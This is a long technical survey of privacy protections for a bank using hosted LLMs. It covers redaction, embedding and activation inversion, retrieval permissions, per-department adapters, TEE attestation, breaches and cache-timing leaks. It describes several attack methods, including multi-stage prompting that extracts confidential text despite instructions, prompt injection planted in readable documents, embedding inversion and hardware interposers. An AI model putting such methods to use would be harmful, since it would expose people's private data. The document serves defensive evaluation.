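Adding one rule for the format of the employee numbers cut the share of them that was missed from 79.8% to zero. The bank should write similar rules for its account and case numbers. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) reports better results on a sample task that turned résumés into profiles, where Presidio caught all the personal data and patterns alone caught 88.9%. The fastest combination that caught everything took 13 milliseconds, or 0.15% of the time the LLM needed to answer. Delay is therefore no reason to skip redaction, but the miss rate varies so much with the text that the bank has to measure it on its own complaints.

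A larger model isn't necessarily better at finding sensitive values. In *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026), a local LLM with 7 billion parameters missed 420 of 3,250 secrets. All 420 were in long server logs, where it missed a third of the keys and network addresses. It caught all the personal data, such as national insurance numbers. The paper recommends running a pattern scanner first. *RedactionBench* (2026) found that small LLMs tuned for redaction did worse than smaller models that only label text.

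Redaction can also make answers worse. Agyemang and colleagues had a small LLM answer 50 prompts with and without redaction, then used the same LLM to pick the better answer in each pair. It picked the answer to the original prompt 78% of the time. They call this loss in quality modest, but the test didn't measure how much better those answers were. A stronger LLM might also handle labels better.

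Jathanna uses realistic substitutes instead of labels such as PERSON-1, so Maria Keller might become Ashley Wise. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, prompts with substitutes scored 94.85% and prompts with labels 81.59%. When Jathanna asked Claude to recover the real values from 100 prompts, it recovered none from prompts with substitutes and 1.53% from prompts with labels. However, if the gateway fails to restore the real name, the mistake is harder to notice with substitutes. An analyst would probably spot a letter to PERSON-1 but might well send one to Ashley Wise.

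### What the remaining text reveals

Replacing details with labels or substitutes can leave in descriptions that identify someone, such as winning last year's chess championship. Agyemang and colleagues tested 20 prompts that identified someone by description instead of by name. A small LLM judged that the redacted text still identified the person in 95% of cases, and in 100% when another local model had also rephrased the text to remove identifying details. The judge already knew whom the text described, so its task was easier than identifying a stranger, although anyone at the provider could look up who won the championship.

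LLMs can also infer unstated personal attributes. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which LLMs accurately inferred people's location and income from ordinary text, at a fraction of the cost of human analysis. Details that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. Jathanna cites an estimate that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of the US population.

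Some methods replace random words to get a form of differential privacy. In the version that Agyemang and colleagues tested, the probability of replacing a word is

p = 1 / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 4, each word has about a 1.8% chance of being changed, so a name that the detector missed would almost certainly stay in the prompt. At ε = 2, the chance is about 12%, which still leaves most missed names in place and starts to damage the rest of the complaint. In testing, changing words this way added almost nothing to ordinary redaction.

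The same problem arises if the bank buys fraud scores from another company. The bank can replace each card number with a random code, using the same code every time so that the supplier can still count payments per card. The amounts, times and shops remain in the data, so someone who knows a few of Keller's purchases may be able to find her record. Jathanna notes that researchers identified people in supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings by matching the ratings with public information.

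### Sending altered embeddings instead of text

An LLM first uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its later layers work only with these embeddings. A customer could do the lookup itself, alter the embeddings and send those instead of text. This requires a provider that accepts embeddings, so the bank couldn't do it through an ordinary text interface. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the table is public, so anyone who sees unaltered embeddings can use it to recover the tokens.

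The Stained Glass Transform, one method of altering embeddings, trains a small network to shift each embedding and add random noise, by amounts that depend on the prompt. The training has two conflicting aims, which are to keep the LLM's answers good and to make the altered embeddings reveal little about the originals.

Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, tested an attack on a related transform with the noise switched off. To see how the attack works, suppose each embedding had only three numbers, with "loan" at (0, 1, 2) and "card" at (6, 3, 1). A transform that adds 5 to the first number sends "loan" as (5, 1, 2), which is closer to "card" than to the original "loan", so looking up the nearest embedding gives the wrong word. But an attacker who runs the transform on a few known words will notice that only the first number changes, and can identify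 "loan" from the other two, (1, 2), which match exactly.

The test used Qwen3.8-27B, whose embeddings have 5,120 numbers, and the transform could shift them in at most 1,024 independent directions. The attack estimated and removed the 64 most important directions. It recovered all 2,794 content tokens in a set of 96 prompts, although the nearest-embedding lookup had failed on about 60% of them. Keeping the transform secret would not have helped, because the attack worked equally well when the attacker had only a separately trained transform of the same design. The transform lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test only slightly, from 82.3% to 80.7%, but it gave no protection against this attacker. These results don't show how well methods that add noise would resist the attack.

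A secret key might help. Roopa and Roopa cite a similar transform with a separate key for each user, which resisted attackers with the wrong key but failed completely against those with the right one. The method in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) applies a secret rotation to the embeddings and preserves the model's answers exactly, but the provider has to run a specially modified model, and the paper claims no formal guarantee.

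Stronger attacks have also reduced the protection that older methods give. In *DeepInvert*, Huang, Hong and Wei (2026) imitated each defence on their own text, so they knew the original of each altered embedding. They trained a model to reverse the alteration, then improved it using the target's embeddings, without knowing the originals. Against a defence called ObfusLM, the attack recovered 73.5% of tokens, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. In a published example from a medical question, it recovered the patient's age and the name of her antidepressant, but only one of the four symptoms that had brought her to hospital, and it got her pulse and temperature wrong.

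Huang and colleagues tested nine defences and found that those that preserved enough information for an LLM to write good answers also preserved enough for the attack to work. Some defences that add noise did protect the text in simple classification tasks. The bank might use one of these to sort complaints by topic, but not to draft replies. Even a defence that hid the prompt completely would not hide the answer, which the provider generates and can read.

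Another proposal is for the customer to run the first layers of the model and send the provider the results, called activations, instead of the text. These activations still contain the text. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from a middle layer of Llama-3. The reconstruction scored 86.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong tokens. None of the four defences they tested, including added noise, fully prevented such attacks. The text survives because different prompts lead to different activations, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt. Their proof covers unaltered activations, so it doesn't rule out protection by noise.

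The embeddings in a retrieval store carry a similar risk. Zhou and colleagues cite attacks that turned stored embeddings, including some from commercial services, back into text close to the original. If the bank rents its store from another company, it should treat the embeddings as no less confidential than the documents.

### Checking permissions during the search

The bank also has to control what its own staff can learn through the assistant. Suppose the retrieval store contains the rulebook, customers' complaints and a file on an investigation into an employee, and an analyst asks why that employee no longer approves refunds. A search based only on similarity would put the investigation file into the prompt.

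The bank could instruct the LLM not to disclose confidential files, but the text of those files would still be in the prompt, and the LLM may not obey. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025, *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*) simulated attacks on an assistant that had such an instruction. The attackers got confidential text out of it by asking a series of harmless-looking questions.

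Checking permissions during the search is safer. The gateway passes the analyst's identity to the database, which returns only passages that this analyst may read, so the LLM never receives the others and can't reveal them. This fails if the assistant searches through a single account with access to everything, because the database then can't distinguish an analyst's searches from an investigator's.

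*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, cites a test in which such database rules cut leaks between tenants from 0.2% of queries to none in 1,000. A difference that small could be due to chance. A better reason to use the rules is that they don't depend on a model's judgement. Filters that do are less reliable. The survey reports that one confidentiality filter caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about. *ARBITER* (2025), which uses an LLM to decide what each role may see, made the right decision 85% of the time.

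Database rules can only be as accurate as the labels on the documents. If someone files the investigation report under general correspondence, every analyst can retrieve it. *AGL-1* (2026) recommends recording the query, the user, the documents and their versions, and the reason for each decision. These records would help the bank find such errors.

The bank also has to consider who will read the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that assistants can leak information during routine work such as drafting emails. An analyst may be allowed to read the bank's internal fraud notes, but a reply to Keller shouldn't quote them. Permissions also don't stop prompt injection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker can plant instructions in a document the user is allowed to read.

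### Models fine-tuned on confidential data

Database permissions can't control access to information that a model has learned through fine-tuning. If the bank fine-tunes one LLM on complaints, personnel files and investigations, information from all three ends up in the same weights, and any user of the model might extract some of it. *Participant-Aware Access Control* proposes that a fine-tuned model inherit the permissions of its training data, so only staff with access to all three collections could use the bank's model.

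*Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes IBM's system, which trains a separate LoRA adapter for each collection. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a shared base model. If one layer of the base model has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, LoRA might train two narrow grids instead, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have only 65,536 weights. Their product has the same shape as the original grid, so the server can add it to the original weights.

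When a user asks a question, IBM's gateway checks the user's identity, role and department against a policy, then selects the permitted adapter that best matches the question. An engineer who asks for database code gets an answer informed by the company's own code, while a contractor without access gets general advice from the base model. Sharing the base model also costs less than running a separate LLM for every department.

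Venkatesh and colleagues describe the design and give examples, but report no measurements of leakage. The design also separates data only between adapters, so anyone with access to the investigations adapter could extract information about any investigation in its training data. If staff are allowed to see only their own cases, the bank should keep the cases in a database and use fine-tuning for general skills, such as writing letters in the bank's style.

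*Permit* (2026) tries to control disclosure inside a single model. In an example based on a medical record, the model gives only a general statement at the lowest permission level and more detail at higher ones. The paper counts a leak when an answer contains text that matches a forbidden field, so a paraphrased leak could go uncounted. The safeguard still depends on the model's behaviour.

Removing personal data before fine-tuning reduces what the model can memorise, but may leave it unable to handle such data properly. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that removing the data caused only a modest loss of general quality, but the models much more often wrote labels such as PERSON in answers that needed a real name.

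### Running an LLM as the bank runs its fraud model

The bank already keeps payment data away from outside providers by scoring payments on its own servers. It could also run an LLM there, but that would take much more memory. The fraud model's 250 trees contain at most 15,750 thresholds and 16,000 final values, which take up about 0.2 megabytes. An LLM with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, and processing prompts requires additional memory.

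| | Fraud model | Open-weight LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Payment data stay on the bank's servers | Prompts and answers stay there too |
| Hardware | Ordinary processors | One or more large graphics processors |
| Quality | Depends largely on the bank's own payment records | Depends largely on which model the bank can afford to run |
| Upkeep | Retrain as fraud changes | Test and install new models; maintain the serving software |

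The costs are also mostly fixed. Suppose a server and the staff time to run it cost $20,000 a month, and a provider charges an average of $4 per million tokens. The server would be cheaper only above 5 billion tokens a month. If the bank's staff asked 10,000 questions a day at 3,000 tokens each, they would use 0.9 billion tokens a month, which would cost $3,600 from the provider. At these assumed prices, the bank would run its own LLM for confidentiality rather than to save money.

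A cheaper arrangement is to run a small LLM locally and send it only the easier questions. Agyemang and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters to decide which requests it could answer itself. It kept 94% of the prompts containing personal data on the local system, but only 38% of those containing program code. After redacting and rephrasing the rest, they found no complete sensitive value in anything sent to the provider from the 500 personal-data prompts, mostly because the local model had kept 472 of them. The bank would probably keep a smaller share, because the test prompts came from simple templates and the quality test didn't cover the local model's answers.

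A local model can also lower cloud costs by rewriting prompts to be more efficient. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony* cut costs by 47.6% on a set of 40 prompts. But the same model missed a third of the secrets in long logs, so it would still need a pattern scanner in front of it.

Self-hosting moves the risk to the bank's own systems. Administrators may be able to read prompts, logs may store them, and the serving software can have security flaws. The hardware can also leak information. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that uses electromagnetic signals from a device running a small LLM to estimate the model's activations and reconstruct the meaning of the prompt. An attacker has to get close to the device, so this matters more for a computer in a public branch than for a server in a locked room.

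### Keller's complaint under each measure

| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or substitutes | Keller's name and account number, if the detector finds them | The chess championship and anything the detector misses |
| Altered embeddings | The complaint, against simple lookups | The complaint, against stronger attacks; the whole reply |
| Permission checks | Files that the analyst may not read | Everything the bank sends to the provider |
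| Separate adapters | Training data from other departments | All data behind an adapter, to anyone who may use it |
| The bank's own LLM | The complaint and reply, from outside providers | Both, to anyone who gets into the bank's servers or logs |

The bank needs permission checks whichever model it uses, because they protect against a different group of people. The bank's own LLM protects the complaint itself best, provided it writes well enough. If the bank has to use an outside provider, redaction is worth the few milliseconds it takes, but a person should handle complaints from customers who are easy to recognise.

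Often the analyst can query the model without mentioning the customer. A question about the rules for a card refused at a hotel needs no name, account number or chess title, and the analyst can add Keller's details to the reply afterwards. The bank has to make this convenient, because none of these measures protects a complaint that an analyst pastes into an unapproved chatbot.

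## Benchmarks and audits of hardware that hides data from the provider

If a complaint like Keller's needs a larger LLM than the bank can run, a provider has to process the text. The provider can do this in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is hardware that hides the text from the provider's own administrators. Cloud companies call this confidential computing. It is far faster than homomorphic encryption, but the bank has to trust the chip makers and the software that runs inside the TEE.

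### From start-up to the encrypted prompt

A processor with a TEE encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only ciphertext. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to work with than SGX, but its users must trust everything in the virtual machine, including the operating system and its background services.

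Encrypted memory is no help if the provider loads software that copies every prompt to a log. Attestation lets the bank check the software before it sends anything:

1. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software it loads.
2. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key stays inside.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and a fingerprint of the public key.
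4. The bank's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions.
5. If both are correct, it encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the private key can read it.
6. The TEE decrypts the prompt and passes it to the graphics processor over an encrypted link. The graphics processor has its own protected mode and its own signed report.
7. The answer returns to the bank encrypted.

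A toy measurement with two-digit numbers shows how step 1 detects a change. The running value starts at 0. For each component, the hardware multiplies the running value by 7, adds the component's number and keeps the last two digits. If the firmware is 12, the operating system 31 and the serving software 44, the value goes from 12 to 15 to 49. If someone changes the operating system to 32, the final value is 56, and the bank's software does not connect. Here, an attacker could easily find another component that brings the value back to 49. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions, for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

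Each check in step 4 has a purpose, and a client that skips one may accept a machine it should refuse.

| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The signature traces back to the chip maker | An ordinary machine could pose as a TEE |
| The measurement is on the approved list | The TEE could run software that logs prompts |
| Debugging is off and the firmware is current | The provider could read the TEE's memory or use a known flaw |
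| The report contains a random number the client has just sent | The provider could reuse an old report |
| The report covers the encryption key | The client could encrypt the prompt to an intruder's key |
| The reports from both processors belong to the same session | The prompt could go to an unprotected graphics processor |

Someone also has to decide which measurements to approve. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that providers can publish their source code and the fingerprints of the finished programs. An auditor reads the code and compares the fingerprints with those in the signed reports. Public logs of old reports let auditors check what ran on a given day.

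### Protecting the provider's weights

Attestation can also protect a model's owner from the operator of the hardware. Suppose the bank runs a provider's LLM on its own servers. The provider delivers encrypted weights, and its key server releases the decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation report shows that it is running the approved software. The bank's administrators can't copy the weights, and the provider doesn't receive the prompts.

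*Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a page from Confidential AI, which sells such systems, contrasts attestation with the usual way of distributing keys in Kubernetes. Kubernetes runs programs across a cluster of machines. Usually, a program presents an identity, and the key server relies on the cluster's central control software to have assigned it correctly, so an administrator who controls that software could obtain the keys. With attestation, the key server relies on the hardware's signature instead.

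The bank could use the same method for its fraud model if it moved scoring to a rented cloud. A thief who copied the encrypted model file could not test payments on it, but the encryption would not prevent model extraction through queries.

Standards for this are at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company OPAQUE has published one, the Weight Custody Manifest. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it illustrates the procedure without testing the protection.

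### Overheads on CPUs and graphics processors

Chrapek and colleagues measured Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel Xeon CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. They also ran the smallest model on a rented Nvidia H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory.

| Hardware | Protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One Xeon | SGX | 4.8–6.2% |
| One Xeon | TDX | 5.5–10.7% |
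| Two Xeons working together | TDX | 12.1–23.8% |
| Two Xeons working together | SGX | Up to 230% |
| One H100 | Nvidia's confidential mode, with a CPU TEE | 4.4–7.5% |

If a server loses 8% of its speed, the provider needs about 8.7% more servers to handle the same traffic, because 1 / 0.92 is about 1.087. The slowdown grew when a model needed two Xeons, partly because the processors encrypt data moving between them and partly because SGX and TDX placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

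Zhu, Yin and colleagues reached a similar result in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), which covers the chip generation that includes the H100. For most typical LLM queries, the slowdown was below 7%, and for larger models and longer texts it was close to zero. Nearly all of it came from moving data between the CPU and the graphics processor, so the slowdown shrinks as the graphics processor spends longer on each batch of data. Both teams had links to the industry. Intel gave Chrapek and colleagues hardware and funding, and Yin co-founded Phala, which sells TEE-based inference. But the studies agree closely, and Chrapek and colleagues published their code and configuration so that others can repeat the tests.

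*Attestable Audits* (2025) estimates a much larger slowdown on graphics processors, about fivefold. The estimate is based on a prototype that ran a compressed model on Amazon's CPU-based TEE, so the direct measurements are better evidence.

Those measurements cover models that fit on one graphics processor. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its fast links to other graphics processors, so a confidential system has to send traffic between processors through the CPU. Between machines, this limits the transfer rate to about 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without protection. The largest LLMs need many graphics processors, so the results for a single H100 probably understate how much protection slows them.

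Nvidia's B100, from the following generation, encrypts its memory and the links. Chrapek and colleagues could not rent one in confidential mode in 2025, but they expected the extra encryption to slow it noticeably. Nvidia, however, advertises nearly the same throughput with and without protection for this generation. A bank that needs a large model should ask the provider for timings of that model on the hardware it will use.

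An LLM can also run on a CPU, which is sometimes cheaper than a graphics processor. When Chrapek and colleagues ran short prompts for a few users at a time, the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a Xeon CPU with TDX. The costs were equal at 128 simultaneous requests, and longer prompts also removed the CPU's advantage. The bank's assistant would probably be cheaper to run on a graphics processor because its prompts include passages from the bank's rulebook, although its load seems light enough to favour the CPU. If staff asked 10,000 questions in an eight-hour day and each answer took 20 seconds, about seven would be in progress at once.

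Low overheads also remove the main reason for a riskier design. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) recounts that early systems such as Slalom kept only the sensitive steps in a TEE and sent the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected graphics processor. Such systems can hide the numbers they send out by adding random noise, then removing it from the results. Preparing the noise in advance saves time, but reusing it can leak information. If a system hides 7 and 12 by adding 58 to both, an observer sees 65 and 70 and learns that the originals differ by 5. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) exploited this kind of reuse in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. Running the whole model inside protected hardware avoids the problem.

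### What the overheads mean for a fraud model

The bank's fraud model does not need a GPU, so it could run entirely in a CPU TEE. Chrapek and colleagues consider CPU TEEs more mature than Nvidia's GPU TEEs and stricter in what they protect. The bank would have a reason to use a CPU TEE if it rented cloud servers for scoring or bought its scores from another company.

Neither study timed decision trees. The bank's 250 trees are small enough to stay in the processor's cache, where the data is already decrypted, so scoring should lose little speed. Fetching a customer's history is more of a concern, because that data has to enter the TEE from outside. The closest available measurement is from Chrapek and colleagues, who ran a document search database and its ranking software inside TDX and found that searches took 6% to 7% longer.

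At Ant International, fetching a customer's history and running the model take up to about 107 milliseconds, which gives a rough idea of the bank's margin. A 20% slowdown would raise this to 128 milliseconds, within the bank's limit of 200. If the TEE doubled the time, the total would be 214 milliseconds, over the limit. Chrapek and colleagues cite slowdowns of hundreds of per cent for some other applications, so the bank should time its own system before moving it.

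If a TEE's measurement includes the model file, the bank also has to approve the new measurement every time it retrains the model. Otherwise its payment systems will not send data to the updated scorer.

### Valid reports from systems that could still leak

Auditors have found many systems in which the hardware produced a valid report but the customer was not fully protected. *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, by Kang's team, examines six TEE-based inference systems and identifies nine recurring classes of failure. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) gives three examples. Verification could succeed even though the system was running a different model from the one the customer had approved. It could also succeed when nobody had checked the generation settings, which affect how the model picks its words, or when there was no evidence that the CPU and the graphics processor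 had taken part in the same inference. In the last case, the bank might receive two genuine reports while an unprotected processor handled its prompt.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of the system Meta built to run AI features on WhatsApp messages. The security company found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One was that the system loaded some configuration files after the hardware had taken the measurement, so changes to those files did not affect it. A malicious Meta employee could have added a setting that made the system load hostile code at start-up, and users' phones would still have accepted the report. Meta fixed the issues that Trail of Bits describes.

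A more basic problem is in the connection between client and TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard protocol for encrypted web connections. An attacker can divert a connection so that the client checks a legitimate server's attestation report but encrypts its data for a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's WhatsApp system and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast. A working group at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, is now using formal verification to develop a better protocol.

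Resellers can weaken the encryption too. Venice, a service that resells other providers' TEE-based inference, advertises end-to-end encryption. Miller explains that the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it, but sends the key for encrypting the answer in a part of the message that Venice's server can read and rewrite. An insider at Venice could substitute another key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported the flaw in November 2026. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed it.

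Volunteers do most of this auditing. According to Miller, the only professional audit of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice was a 2025 review of dstack, a component all three share. Miller knew of no TEE-based inference provider with a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) that covered these systems. The number of known flaws therefore depends a good deal on how hard people have looked. Meta's 28 issues came from a paid audit, and a service with no published findings may not have had one.

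### Two breaches in November 2026

Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference, disclosed in November 2026 that an attacker had been able to read customers' requests. Kang points out that the TEE hardware worked as designed. Miller adds that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode and that the attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

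A test with canary credentials revealed the leak. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to Phala's notice. OpenRouter, a router, sent Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November, which was most of Phala's traffic, and sent none after that date. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported that some of Phala's live traffic passed through software in the same kind of bypass mode.

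Phala had disclosed another incident five months earlier. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), an attacker used a flaw in the company's management interface to alter some customers' confidential virtual machines. The attacker added a script that ran before the customer's own software and may have read passwords and other secrets after the machine decrypted them. Phala told the affected customers to replace the machines and change their secrets.

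NEAR AI's breach came from a flaw inside the TEE. The company serves models with SGLang, a widely used open-source program with an administrative function for updating a model's weights. Miller explains that this function can run incoming data as code. NEAR AI had not set a password for the function and relied on a proxy, a program that screens incoming requests, to block outsiders. A second flaw, in the proxy, let an attacker's request through.

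NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the attacker could have observed requests on one server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. A customer who checked the measurement beforehand would have found that it matched the approved version of the software, because the flaw was part of that version. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing keeps data from the machine's operator but doesn't protect against flaws in the software running inside the protected environment.

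Because the code was open source, outsiders could have found the problem first. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software released since July. In August it noted the missing password, and in September that only the proxy separated the administrative functions from the internet. It missed both the flaw in the proxy and the function that could run code.

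### Attacks on the chips

Researchers have also broken the hardware protection itself. Many of these attacks use an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot. The data passing through it is encrypted, but an attacker can still look for patterns or replace current data with an older copy. For example, if the TEE changes an encrypted setting, an attacker who recorded the earlier ciphertext can restore it. If the processor doesn't detect the replacement, it will use the old setting.

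| Attack | Published | Affected TEEs | What the attacker needs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel, AMD and Nvidia | An interposer and control of the operating system's core | Schneier |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | An interposer and control of the server | The Hacker News |
| Mior and Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the cloud host | The Hacker News |

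Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays that the TEE.fail attack is cheap and simple and takes about three minutes. Two attacks from the previous month, Battering RAM and Wiretap, worked only on machines with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on current machines. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop, an attack that puts old encrypted data back into memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior lets an attacker read data, change a TEE's memory and forge attestation reports.

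Intel and AMD have said that their TEEs are not designed to stop physical attacks with interposers. Schneier objects that TEEs are supposed to keep out the people who control the machine. How much these attacks matter to the bank depends on whom it distrusts. A technician in the data centre can plug an interposer into a memory slot, and so can a provider that decides to spy on its customers, but an intruder who breaks in over the internet or a support employee in another city can't.

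Forged reports are especially serious because every other check depends on the reports being genuine. Anyone who extracts a signing key from one machine may be able to sign reports for software that never ran in a TEE. Chip makers can revoke a key only if they know it was stolen, and a careful attacker will hide the theft.

An attestation report also doesn't show whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* discusses a remedy called Proof of Cloud, in which witnesses vouch that a particular TEE belongs to a cloud operator. The article also reports that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement from Google for machines with TDX or SEV-SNP. Until such evidence becomes standard, the bank needs a contract that states where the machines are and who has physical access to them.

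*Attestable Audits* suggests running the same computation on TEEs from different makers, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. This makes a false result easier to detect, but it also increases the risk of a leak, because every TEE receives the confidential data and one broken TEE is enough to leak it.

Side channels remain even if the chips work perfectly. *Agentic Witnessing* warns that the time an LLM takes to generate each token can reveal something about the text, and someone outside the TEE can measure that time.

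### Proving what the software inside can do

Manual audits missed flaws in Venice's and NEAR AI's systems. An alternative is formal verification, in which researchers write a mathematical proof about a program and a computer checks it. Within its assumptions, the proof covers every possible run of the program. Kang's Confine, published in December 2026, applies this method to inference inside a TEE. Its proof establishes what the program identified in the attestation report can do with a prompt.

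Confine consists of two designs. Verity is an inference service that Kang's team wrote to be verifiable. They proved that each successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns only through the requesting client's encrypted channel.

The first of these properties is hard to guarantee because LLM servers reuse memory. Suppose Alice asks about her medical record, and the server then reuses her part of the KV cache for Bob's request without clearing it. A bug could let Alice's leftover entries influence Bob's answer. Ordinary memory-safety checks would not detect this, because the server is allowed to read that memory.

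Bastion, the other design, was developed with help from Kang's collaborators at Intrinsic Technologies. It uses an existing program, llama2.c, unchanged. The proof shows that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and can send output only to one designated private channel, so it can't keep a copy of a prompt on disk. Unlike Verity's proof, it doesn't establish that the answer is correct, and it doesn't cover the program that reads from the channel.

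Both demonstrations are small. Verity runs Qwen3-0.6B, and Bastion supports models with the layout of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. The size of the software matters more than the number of parameters, because Bastion's proof already holds for any weights in that layout. The program llama2.c is a compact teaching example that handles one prompt at a time. A commercial server batches requests from many tenants, shares caches and splits models across graphics processors, and a proof would have to cover all of that code.

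An attempt to prove the same property for SGLang, as NEAR AI had configured it, should fail at the weight-update function, because that function could let outsiders' data run as code. Much of the method's value is in finding such problems before an attacker does. The proofs assume that the hardware does not leak secrets, so they do not protect against TEE.fail or Mior.

### What companies offer

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI features on its own devices. Kang lists it among the services that limit the provider's access to data in this way. Private Cloud Compute shows that a company can run such a system for very many users, but Apple did not build it as a general inference service for other companies' applications.

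Cohere's Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models, is closer to what the bank needs. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that an encrypted version went on sale on 16 September 2026 at no extra cost. It combines Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with Nvidia processors in confidential mode. Cohere says that the protection covers the links between processors and that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read customers' data.

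Manoj Govindassamy, Cohere's director of serving inference, told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report. But Kerner found it unclear whether the system verifies each request or only checks the environment once at start-up, which would miss any later change. Cohere also plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log data. Until then, customers can verify that the approved software is running but must rely on Cohere's account of what it does.

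OpenAI is at an earlier stage with its private inference feature. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company presented it in September 2026 and that chief executive Sam Altman announced tests with a small group of customers on 25 November. Prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside isolated hardware that customers can verify. The Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the product is in alpha, an early test phase, and has no published price. A companion feature runs automated safety checks without showing the content to OpenAI's staff.

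The large cloud companies have the hardware but had not built it into their main LLM services when *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed them in September. Google and Amazon rent out confidential machines, but Vertex AI and Bedrock did not offer TEE-protected inference through their ordinary interfaces. *Beyond Training* judged that providers could add it within two to three years if a regulator required it.

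Smaller providers such as NEAR AI already sell TEE-based access to open models. Miller estimates that TEE-based services carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so few customers have tested them at scale. Before the bank sends complaints to any of these services, its own software should verify the reports and refuse to connect if a check fails. If the bank connects through a router or reseller, it also has to confirm that the encryption covers both the prompt and the answer.

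## Measurements of timing, traffic and model identity on live services

Even if the bank encrypts every prompt and checks every attestation report, outsiders can measure how quickly a provider answers and how large its encrypted packets are, and both can reveal something about the text. Researchers have measured these leaks on commercial services and tested whether the services run the models they advertise.

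### What a fast reply reveals about someone else's prompt

When an LLM server finds the beginning of a prompt in its KV cache, it skips processing that part, so the reply starts sooner. A server that processes 10,000 prompt tokens a second takes 0.5 seconds to process a new prompt of 5,000 tokens. If the first 4,750 tokens are in the cache, it processes only the other 250, which takes 0.025 seconds. If tenants share the cache, a stranger who sends a guess and gets a fast reply learns that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

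The guess must match from the first token, because the stored values for each token depend on all the tokens before it. Someone with a leaked merger agreement could check whether another tenant had pasted it at the start of a prompt. The bank's assistant puts its standing instructions first, so the attacker would also need an exact copy of those.

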